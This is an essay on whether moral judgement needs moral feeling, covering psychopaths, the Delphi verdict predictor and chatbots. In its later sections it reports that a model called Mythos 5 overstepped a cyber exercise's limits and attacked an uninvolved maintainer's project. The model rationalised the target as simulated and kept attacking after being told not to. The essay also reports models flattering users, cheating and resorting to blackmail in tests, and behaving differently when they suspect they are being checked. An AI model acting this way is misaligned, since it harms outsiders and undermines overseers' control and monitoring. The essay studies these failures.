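Philosophers draw opposite conclusions from the research on psychopaths. Sackris quotes Prinz as saying that psychopaths "do not possess moral concepts", or at least have very different ones from ours. He also reports that Smith doesn't think they really make moral judgements. Externalists can cite Cima's finding that psychopaths know what is wrong and don't care.

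There is good evidence that adult psychopaths can sort simple cases correctly, so people don't seem to need moral feelings of normal strength to do this. But Prinz requires only a disposition to feel blame or guilt, and psychopaths' feelings are weak rather than absent. For example, a psychopath may be furious with someone who cheats him. Young offenders seem to have wider difficulties than adults. SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggests that moral reasoning may improve with age, or that adults may just be better at giving acceptable answers.

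Psychopaths might also reach ordinary verdicts in an unusual way. Some brain-scanning studies found that they had less activity in the amygdala, which helps to process fear, and more in areas involved in deliberate reasoning. But Sackris describes a 2022 analysis of 25 such studies that found no reduction in amygdala activity. It also reproduced none of the results of an earlier analysis, although the two had 16 studies in common.

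Psychopaths seem to have more trouble with the reasons acts are wrong. Levy concludes that they don't understand wrongness insofar as it depends on causing distress, though they may understand other moral rules. They would then be like Eleanor, who knows that eating meat is wrong but can't explain why. The evidence here is weaker because it comes mainly from Blair's 20 patients and small groups of students.

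Sackris doubts that anyone could lose only moral judgement, because the brain doesn't seem to have a separate faculty for it. This is a good objection to Cleckley's comparison with colour blindness, but it doesn't undermine Levy's conclusion. A person who doesn't find fear unpleasant could easily miss what is wrong with threatening people, even without a fault in any specifically moral part of the brain.

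The experiments show least about motivation. Psychopaths' crimes don't prove that their moral judgements fail to motivate them, because the non-psychopathic offenders in Cima's study had also committed murders and sexual offences, and few people would say that they made no moral judgements. A psychopath might have the weak desire that Lenman requires but nearly always act on a stronger one. To refute Lenman, researchers would have to find someone who makes moral judgements without any such desire, and a high score on a checklist can't show that someone lacks it.

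## A system trained to predict human moral verdicts

A verdict predictor is a system trained to output the moral verdict that people would give on a described case. It only has to work out which acts other people condemn, which may be all that the prisoners in Aharoni's study were doing. It does the same job as Tom's list, but for cards that nobody has read yet.

To build a verdict predictor, researchers collect descriptions of acts along with people's verdicts on them, train a model to predict the verdict from the description, and test it on descriptions held out of training. The best-known example is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that the public sent it over four million queries.

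### How Delphi learned

Delphi's training data, the Norm Bank, contain about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from four existing collections. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people who supplied the judgements were mostly educated white Americans doing small paid tasks online. Some of the 1.7 million are variants that the researchers generated automatically. For example, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", for which the correct output is "no, it is kind".

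The researchers started with a language model already trained to answer common-sense questions. They then trained it to classify each act as good, bad or a matter of personal choice, and to add a short phrase such as "it's rude". The earlier training helped a great deal. The model was 86.9% accurate after training on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank examples, compared with 93.2% after training on all of them.

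In the main test, crowdworkers checked Delphi's answers to 1,000 new cases and accepted 92.8% of them. GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 79.5%, though neither had trained on the Norm Bank. The crowdworkers accepted any answer they found plausible, and giving a plausible answer is easier than predicting exactly what someone would say.

Delphi could also take account of context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations that added details to simple acts in this way. The added details always moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases by a similar amount.

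### Where Delphi failed

Visitors to the website soon found stranger answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Delphi also had trouble with unlawful acts. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' example of running a red light because you are in a hurry, which should never be an excuse. Delphi also got the query "Mass genocide for greater good" wrong.

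These are bad predictions, since hardly anyone would excuse genocide. Prejudice is a different problem, because a system that accurately predicts prejudiced people's verdicts will output prejudiced verdicts. To test for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences, most often those about poor or homeless people. The figure fell to 0.2% when the researchers changed "have" to "should have", so some of the disagreement may have been about whether people actually enjoy these rights.

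Jiang and colleagues built two successors to Delphi, called Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid. For Delphi+, they collected new human judgements on queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. This reduced the disagreements about human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. Delphi-Hybrid breaks a situation into parts, applies rules such as "do not kill" alongside Delphi's predictions, and selects the verdict that best fits them all. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on deliberately difficult cases and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games.

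### From a near-perfect correlation to a change of one letter

General language models can predict moral verdicts well without special training on morality. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings from earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.95. Some researchers took this to suggest that models could replace human participants in psychology experiments.

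A model's answers can correlate strongly with people's even if they are too extreme. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with four models. The models' answers often correlated strongly with people's, but tended to exaggerate the effects found in people and to vary less from one run to the next.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that models did well on Dillion's scenarios because similar text was common in their training data. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. Each of 374 people in the US rated either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both. Here are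 some of the average ratings, with those of a small version of GPT-4:

| What the person did | People | GPT-4 (mini) |
|---|---|---|
| cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| cut off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
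| set traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| set traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |

The rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, but GPT-4's by only 0.42. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher for the original scenarios, and at between 0.46 and 0.64 for the reworded ones. One of the four models, Centaur, was trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. Its ratings moved by 1.25 points, hardly more than those of the model it was built from.

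Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar wording but not to similar meaning. That may be too broad, since Delphi responded correctly when someone killed the bear to save a child rather than to please one. Schröder and colleagues also chose rewordings that would expose the problem, and the models they tested are now old. A stronger model might easily distinguish shaming an elder from shaving him. But the study shows that a model can reach a correlation of 0.97 on familiar scenarios and still make large errors on slightly different ones.

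Models can also make the opposite mistake and change their verdicts when nothing important has changed. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports a 2024 study in which leading models gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60 to 80% of the time. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that some human biases are stronger in models. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) found that verdicts from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite can also depend on who the user is, which shouldn't affect a forecast of what people would say about an act.

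Larger models predict people better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with people's choices in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance between a model's preferences and people's was proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large would be about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation, so other differences between models must matter too.

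### What 0.83 means

Suppose someone gives a verdict predictor a new case in which a man reads his sister's diary because he is worried that she is ill. The system outputs 0.83 for "people would call this wrong".

To see where such a number comes from, consider how training works. In the usual method, the system gives each possible verdict a probability and receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the verdict that a person actually chose. Suppose 83 out of 100 people call acts like this one wrong. The average penalty then depends on the system's output as follows:

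| Output for "wrong" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 |

In training, the penalty is lowest when the system's output matches the share of people who say "wrong", so a well-trained system is a substitute for a poll. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, argues that nobody could reasonably expect such a system to do more than mimic the population that supplied its data.

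The output 0.83 is the chance that a randomly chosen rater would call reading the diary wrong, which can differ from the chance that it is wrong. The system may have learned that people are divided, with 83% calling the act wrong. Or it may have learned that people all agree about such cases, and it gives an 83% probability that they would all call this act wrong. Suppose the raters are suitable people, and an act is wrong when *most* suitable people would disapprove of it. Then reading the diary is certainly wrong if people are divided, and has an 83% chance of being wrong if they all agree. If *all* suitable people have to disapprove, it is certainly not wrong if people are divided, but the chance is still 83% if they all agree.

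Delphi's designers trained it to predict what people would say, so its output "it's wrong" is closer to Hare's inverted-commas use of "wrong" than to a moral opinion. It looks like an opinion because Delphi printed it without any number. The comparison with Hare doesn't extend to a chatbot that states moral views as its own.

### From "people would call it wrong" to "it is wrong"

The basic equation offers a way to get from the prediction to a moral conclusion. Suppose Tom, who has never felt disapproval, uses the predictor and learns that 83% of people would call it wrong to read the diary. He could then reason like this:

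1. Most people would call it wrong to read the diary.
2. These people are informed, impartial and calm, and they call acts wrong because they disapprove of them.
3. So reading the diary would produce disapproval in most informed and impartial people who considered it calmly.
4. An act is wrong if and only if it would produce disapproval in most such people.
5. So reading the diary is wrong.

The fourth step is the basic equation. If it is a priori, Tom can rely on it without any evidence. If it were only a generalisation from experience, somebody would first need some other way of finding out what is wrong, to check that the acts such people disapprove of really are wrong. So if there is an a priori equation for *wrong*, a being without moral feelings could in principle gain moral knowledge from predictions.

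But this reasoning requires three things that Tom can't get from the number 0.83: an understanding of "wrong", a response that isn't already a judgement of wrongness, and raters in suitable conditions.

#### The left side: understanding "wrong"

On Johnston's view, people can see that the basic equation is true because they already know how to use the concepts in it. The equation therefore can't give Tom the concept *wrong*.

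If researchers replaced "wrong" with "blick" throughout the training data and started with a model that had never processed any other text, the model could learn to predict "blick" as accurately as it would have predicted "wrong", because the training rewards only a match with the raters' labels. It could forecast the label, much as a program might forecast which parcels will get a blue sticker, but nothing in it would connect the label with condemning anyone.

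Delphi differs slightly from this case because its underlying model had learned from a great deal of ordinary writing that contains the word "wrong", so perhaps it can use the word deferentially. On Butlin's account, a system can borrow our concepts only if its task concerns the world and not just words. Delphi's task was to match what people wrote about acts, so it is hard to say whether it meets this condition.

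A model trained on ordinary text may not learn to separate moral wrongness from other faults. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked models to rate how moral various actions were and, separately, how grammatical sentences were, and found that some models conflate different kinds of good. Delphi's training data don't sharply distinguish them either, because its designers doubted that moral norms differ in kind from social conventions. Delphi's outputs included "it's dangerous" for throwing a metal ball and "it's rude" for throwing a meatball. A model could score highly on such data with only a broad notion of things people object to.

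#### The right side: a response other than judging it wrong

Tom's second step assumes that when people call an act wrong, they have a response called disapproval. But the Norm Bank records what people said, not what they felt. The only response that the predictor forecasts is the verdict itself. If we use that in the equation, we get:

*x is wrong if and only if suitable people would judge x to be wrong under suitable conditions.*

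This could still be true, and even a priori. Wright's own equations concern people's best judgements. But Tom can't understand what these people are judging unless he already has the concept of wrongness. Without another response to put on the right-hand side of the equation, the predictor has information only about when people make a certain judgement, not about what the judgement is. If all the raters also meant only "what others call wrong" by "wrong", their verdicts would have no definite content, as in Lenman's regress.

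Researchers could train a system on anger, guilt or sweating palms instead of words. That would give Tom a response he could identify without the concept *wrong*, but it would make the equation harder to believe, because football supporters are often furious with a referee whose decision was correct. Counting only anger at wrongdoing would put "wrong" back on the right-hand side of the equation. And if blame and wrongdoing can only be understood together, like amusement and funniness, Tom could not learn what blame is from any record of raw feelings.

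#### Suitable conditions

Delphi's designers took their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a procedure for finding patterns in people's moral judgements. But Rawls wanted the judgements of competent people in conditions that favour good judgement. Delphi's raters might have been tired or prejudiced, and most of them lived in one country. As a result, Delphi called it normal to eat with your left hand in India, where many people find it unclean and offensive.

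Tom might try to correct for this. Suppose he is 83% sure that most ordinary raters would condemn the man who read the diary. He also thinks that when most raters condemn an act, there is a 90% chance that informed, impartial and calm people would too, and that when most raters don't condemn it, there is a 20% chance that such people would. The chance that suitable people would condemn the man is then:

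0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.20 = 0.78

The predictor gives the 0.83 but not the 0.90 or the 0.20. To estimate those, Tom has to know who the suitable people are, and Wright thinks this is partly a moral question.

The repairs to Delphi support Wright's point. The researchers had to decide which topics needed more data and which moral principles to build in. They took the principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, not from Delphi's predictions. Without a view about whose judgement to trust and when, a verdict predictor only forecasts how people would answer a poll. People have sometimes agreed that terrible acts were acceptable, and a system that accurately predicted their verdicts would have labelled those acts acceptable too.

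If Tom had everything he needed, he could know that reading the diary is wrong. But, like Eleanor, he would know it only on someone else's word. His reasoning does not involve the sister's privacy or the brother's worry.

### Moral performance and moral competence

A group of philosophers and scientists, including some at Google DeepMind, addressed this gap in a 2026 *Nature* paper that they present as a roadmap for evaluating language models. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). A predictor could therefore perform perfectly without being morally competent.

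The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for their use of it. Linguists usually use the distinction when performance is worse than competence, as when a tired speaker makes mistakes. With language models, the worry is that performance may be better than competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if moral competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. The roadmap's less demanding definition requires sensitivity to moral reasons, which Tom might have without feeling anything.

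The roadmap describes three obstacles to testing for competence. A model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the problem, which the roadmap calls the facsimile problem. Moral questions also involve many considerations, and some details of a case don't matter. Norms also differ between cultures and areas of life, so tests can't rely on a single answer key.

Most existing tests measure performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 studies and found that all but one scored models on their verdicts. Fifty-two compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. About half of the studies asked for justifications. *Position* (2026) notes that such evaluations typically check justifications for consistency or ask people to rate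 them, but don't test whether the reasoning supports the verdict.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) went beyond verdicts and tested whether models could pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them with moral reasons, reach a coherent judgement and recognise missing information. According to MINT Lab, models generally did better than non-experts on standard scenarios. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words, and several models did significantly worse than people. The standard scenarios had apparently made the task easier, because whoever writes a short moral puzzle has already decided which facts to include.

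A model may also agree with people's verdicts but explain the conduct being judged differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared five models with people on cases in which someone reports or doesn't report wrongdoing at work. The models' moral judgements resembled people's, but the motives they attributed to the person did not. Motives are often among the reasons for a verdict, so this is some evidence that a model's verdicts can match people's but depend on different things.

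### Tracking verdicts or tracking reasons

The roadmap recommends changing one detail of a case at a time. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie is part of planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added but not when the day changes. The roadmap also recommends new and peculiar problems whose answers can't be in the training data, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother.

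Models that fail these tests aren't tracking the reasons. But an ideal verdict predictor would pass, and so would the Martian who predicted everything Ines would say, because people excuse lies about surprise parties and ignore the day of the week. To separate tracking verdicts from tracking reasons, researchers need cases in which people's verdicts depart from their own reasons.

Suppose the raters say that it is wrong for a landlord to turn someone away because of her hair colour or her favourite football team. They explain that these things have nothing to do with whether she would be a good tenant. But nearly all of them think it is fine to turn her away because of her regional accent. They have not noticed that their reason applies equally to accents. A system that tracks their verdicts would output "fine" for the accent, whereas one that tracks their reasons would output "wrong".

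A model trained on ordinary text might pass this test by repeating what critics of such landlords have written. Researchers could prevent this by inventing both the society and the trait it ignores, much as Kim and colleagues did with the gems from their fictional island. They would also need many such exceptions to rule out random errors by the model.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes a different test, which challenges each step of the argument a model gives for its verdict. A model that only imitates moral reasoning should fail when someone questions a step. The test may expose weak imitations, but the Martian could meet every challenge by predicting how Ines would reply. Looking inside the model might reveal what its verdict depends on. According to the same paper, researchers can trace some causes within smaller models, but not well enough to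 confirm that a verdict depends on morally relevant considerations.

The landlord test also has a limit. The raters might reply that accents are different, and give a further reason. Someone then has to decide whether that reason is good or an excuse, and polling the same raters again can't settle the question.

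## Chatbots that state moral views and act with or against them

A verdict predictor only outputs verdicts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also call acts right or wrong, but they give reasons when asked and refuse some requests. If developers connect them to other software, they can also carry out long tasks, during which they may do things they would call wrong.

### From predicting text to answering

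Developers make such a chatbot in two stages, as described in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). In the first, a language model learns to predict text, mostly written by people. In the second, called post-training, the developers train it to produce the responses of a particular character, usually an "AI assistant" that they want to be helpful, harmless and honest. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. The developers cannot anticipate every situation, so the model fills in the rest of the character from what it learned about people in the first stage.

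Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to read your sister's diary because you are worried about her. After only the first stage of training, the model continues the text as some writer might, and its probability for "wrong" is a prediction about text. After post-training, it might answer, "I think so, because she hasn't agreed to it. Could you ask her how she is?" Post-training doesn't reward the model for matching the average person, so it can disagree with most people, as Brink's amoralist does. Hare's inverted-commas account therefore fits it less well than it fits Delphi, but the model might still use "wrong" for whatever its trainers would call wrong.

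It also isn't obvious whose opinion the answer expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in a novel, and an author doesn't condemn theft just by writing a character who does. Similarly, an actor who plays a doctor and says "You have arthritis" hasn't diagnosed anyone. But if the actor played the part all day in a real clinic and wrote real prescriptions, the patients would have to take the performance seriously, whatever the actor privately thought. The assistant is in a similar position once it refuses real requests and sends real emails.

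Refusing also makes an assistant's output something like the shopper's list in Anscombe's story. When the assistant refuses to guess the password to the sister's diary, its output affects whether anyone reads the diary. The predictor's output is more like the detective's list, because if it doesn't match what people say, the mistake is in the output.

### Applying Jackson and Pettit's test

On Jackson and Pettit's second way of believing, to believe that an act is right is to have certain dispositions, including the disposition to want and choose what is right, which Tom the amoralist lacked. Testing for these dispositions suits chatbots because it doesn't require knowing what they feel.

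One refusal isn't enough to pass. An assistant might refuse every request that contains the word "diary", whether or not the request is wrong. Its choices have to change when the moral facts change, even when nobody has asked for a moral opinion. The worried brother might give the assistant access to the family computer and ask it to find out whether his sister is ill. If it then opens her private messages, it has done much the same thing it called wrong a minute earlier.

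*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* compares chatbots' stated moral verdicts with their conduct. It uses stories like the ones Haidt told his students, about acts that break a taboo but hurt nobody. In the first part, GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5 judged these acts much as people do, but were slightly more lenient and less supportive of stopping them. The models' ratings of how wrong an act was depended on their ratings of how much it bothered them, not on their ratings of how harmful it was. People show the same pattern, so a model can apparently learn it from text.

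In the second part, GPT-5 received direct requests to help with such acts. It consistently condemned the acts but frequently helped with them. It always refused in a comparison case where the user openly meant harm.

GPT-5 may judge an act wrong without judging it wrong to help, although its behaviour looks like the amoralist's combination of a moral verdict and indifference to it. Many people think it would be wrong to eat a dead pet but none of their business if someone else does. A librarian who disapproves of a book may still fetch it from the shelf. We could treat GPT-5's help as a failure only if we knew that it also judged *helping* to be wrong. The results do suggest that its verdicts and its refusals depend on different things, since it called disgusting but harmless acts wrong, but only malice reliably led it to refuse.

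Kilov and colleagues cite other research in which models discussed moral concepts well but didn't apply them consistently when making decisions. They suggest this may be a "capability overhang", meaning that the models have an ability that better training or instructions could bring out. Their own experiments don't test this, because they scored written answers about cases rather than actions, and a model could get the top score and still act against the moral views it states.

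### The same model, asked and not asked

An act that clearly hurts someone would make a better test case than one involving a dead dog. Such a case arose by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

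Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 had been working from a written summary of its progress, so they could change the information it had by editing the summary. They made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise. Then, starting from the same edited summary, they either let the model continue the task or asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

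After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When it continued the task instead of answering a question, it attacked in every run, even after all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

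The case of Mythos 5 differs from that of Patrick, who agreed that he ought to help a persecuted stranger but couldn't be bothered. Patrick made his judgement and ignored it on the same occasion, whereas the researchers asked their question in one run and observed the attack in another. In many runs, the model may therefore never have considered whether the attack was wrong. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A person absorbed in a difficult job can also do something they would have condemned if asked.

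When models did consider the matter, they often stated that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly bad argument for this conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than any other model they compared, and they found none for the opposite conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

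An amoralist doesn't need excuses. If Patrick doesn't care about his obligation, he needn't persuade himself that the stranger is an actor. So the model's excuses could be a sign that its moral verdicts influence what it does, like the excuses of someone who is ashamed. But the model could also have made them without any concern for the maintainer. The rules allowed attacks only on targets inside the exercise, so a model trained to finish tasks within the rules had to count the maintainer as inside.

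Good conduct is also hard to interpret. In a second experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The grounds for holding back in GPT-5.5's reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, whereas those in Opus 5.5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Holding back because of a practical obstacle doesn't show moral restraint. Even Opus 5.5 may not have shown it, because the newer Claude models' reasoning often included suspicions that someone was checking their conduct. Blair faced a similar problem with psychopaths who hoped that the hospital would release them.

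These experiments covered only cybersecurity tasks, and they relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that post-training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, post-training gives a model some of the dispositions that Jackson and Pettit describe, but only in some settings. An assistant that refuses to help with fraud when a user asks, but attacks a stranger halfway through a task, doesn't fit the philosophers' amoralist, who is unmoved in every setting. It also lacks the stable dispositions that would make it natural to say it believes such attacks are wrong.

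### Representations that do an emotion's work

Sentimentalists would say this leaves out the most important question, whether the assistant ever feels anything about what it condemns. Nobody can yet observe that directly, but researchers can look for states inside a model that affect its behaviour the way emotions affect ours.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for them in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get an "emotion vector". For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, if the guilt stories averaged (5, 2) and the average across emotions was (3, 2), the guilt vector would be (2, 0). They also removed patterns common in unemotional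 text.

The vectors responded to the meaning of a message and not just to emotional words. In one test, only the number changed in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the vectors' activity varied as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

To find out whether the vectors also influence what the model does, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" scored 1374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74).

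A correlation could arise even if the vectors had no effect on the scores, so the researchers then added a vector while the model processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that started level with another and gained 212 points would beat it about 77% of the time. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors affect how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks and resorts to blackmail in tests.

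They call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the term doesn't imply that the model experiences anything. A burglar alarm does part of what fear does, since it detects danger and makes people run, but nobody thinks it is afraid. The model's states do much more of what an emotion does, because they respond to a wide range of situations and change many kinds of choice. But we can't tell from a longer list of causes and effects whether there is also a feeling, for much the same reason that Mary couldn't learn from her library what red looks like.

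There is even some doubt about whether the vectors play the role of emotions. They represent an emotion concept wherever it is relevant, including when the emotion is the user's. One test message, for example, came from someone who felt terrible about forgetting their mother's birthday. Ines can think about a friend's guilt without being guilty herself, and most of the time the thought wouldn't make her behave like a guilty person. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting pattern of activity specific to the assistant, although the model can use earlier parts of a conversation and could keep track of the assistant's emotions that way.

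Prinz holds that judging an act wrong is being disposed to feel blame or guilt about it. The experiment on preferences measured which activities the model would choose, not which it would condemn, so it doesn't test whether a model meets even a functional version of this condition. A closer test would be to suppress the vectors for anger and guilt and check whether the model still called fraud wrong. If it did, its verdicts wouldn't depend on those states, and a sentimentalist would have less reason to count them as moral judgements.

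Johnston probably wouldn't count the artificial boost as the relevant kind of response, because it made activities more attractive regardless of what was good about them. It is closer to an urge to turn doorknobs than to revulsion at hurting an animal. The model's ordinary responses are a better candidate, since they depend on what the activity is. But for Johnston a feeling *presents* something as good or bad, and it isn't clear that a pattern of internal activity can do this for a model that may experience nothing.

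### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that no amount of the right behaviour would make up for a lack of feeling. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that is physically and behaviourally identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and apologise for its mistakes without ever feeling sympathy or remorse. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform.

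Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, because it has never felt pain and doesn't understand what she is complaining about. Likewise, a robot that carries someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, not acting to relieve aching arms. Véliz concludes that beings without feeling cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

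Véliz requires knowing what pleasure and pain are like in general, but not experience of every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. The patients who never feel bodily pain could meet this condition through other kinds of suffering, such as grief.

Part of the argument is out of date. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that people can only program it, but users now change chatbots' answers every day by arguing with them. Véliz could reply that the chatbot only appears to be convinced, but that reply depends on the claim about feeling, so it can't separately support that claim.

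Véliz also worries about the practical effects of treating algorithms as moral agents. The companies that build and use them may escape blame for the harm they do, and punishing a machine that values nothing would be "mere staging". This is a good reason not to let a company blame its chatbot, but weaker evidence that the chatbot makes no moral judgements, because we hold parents responsible for some of what their children do even though children have moral opinions.

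### Whether function is enough

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines engineers who can give a robot any ability except consciousness, and argues that they could still build a moral agent. The robot would need to act on beliefs and desires, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons, and understand why acts are right or wrong. Semler argues that none of these abilities has to involve experience. For example, someone can want a pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling any yearning for it.

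Semler discusses a case from Raffaele Rodogno that is much like Tom's. A blind woman has a device that gives her the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. Rodogno thinks she can't grasp how colours are connected with moods, because those connections depend on how the colours look, and that someone without moral emotions similarly can't fully grasp the concept *morally wrong*. Semler answers that the blind woman could learn the connections from other people, or guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Saysani's results with people born blind support Semler's answer.

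Pain is a harder case. Semler grants that a being without experience can't have the whole concept of pain, but says it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. When we think about someone else's pain, we don't feel it either. So the robot could step off the woman's foot because she is in pain and pain is bad.

Véliz would say that the robot's "bad" is only an entry on a list. The disagreement is about whether a being can know by description that pain is bad and treat that as a reason in its own right, or whether it must always take that reason from beings that can suffer. The same question arose about the Martian who reasoned from the grieving woman's situation. Semler's robot seems able to explain and extend its moral views as well as that Martian could, so it may well understand why hurting people is wrong. It is less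 clear that its engineers could have known what to build if nobody had ever been hurt.

Semler doesn't claim that existing systems meet these conditions, and AISI's experiment suggests that Mythos 5 failed one of them. Responding to moral reasons requires what Semler calls regulative control, an agent's ability to change what it does when the relevant facts change. When the researchers changed the facts up to 16 times over, the model changed its answers but not its conduct. So on Semler's view, one can deny that Mythos 5 was responding properly to moral reasons in those runs without deciding whether it feels anything.

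### Leaving the question open

One can accept the evidence about functional emotions without taking a view on whether a model feels them. Sofroniew and colleagues come close to doing this. They say that their results don't imply that models have experiences, but they don't use the results to argue that models have none. Véliz admits that nobody can prove that algorithms lack feelings, but adds that the same is true of rocks, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that algorithms have feelings.

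Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, asks when a language model behaves well enough for people to use it, and proposes ten criteria. These include whether its conduct agrees with widely accepted moral principles, whether it adjusts to context, and whether it accepts correction. Brophy sets aside whether a language model could be a moral agent, but assumes that current models have no real moral understanding or agency.

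AISI's findings make one of Brophy's suggestions look risky. Brophy would judge a model's explanation by whether people can follow it and find it morally well grounded, even if the model produced it after the decision and it doesn't describe what caused the decision. Mythos 5 produced explanations that would have excused its conduct if they had been sound, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such explanations can make it harder for monitoring systems to detect problems. Brophy's criteria would still count against the model, because they cover its conduct as well as its explanations.

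Anyone who suspends judgement about whether chatbots feel anything still has to decide whom to blame when one does something wrong. Brophy thinks the blame probably lies with designers, companies or regulators, and Véliz also blames the people who build and manage the system. If engineers ever built Semler's robot, it could deserve some of the blame, even though punishment wouldn't hurt it.
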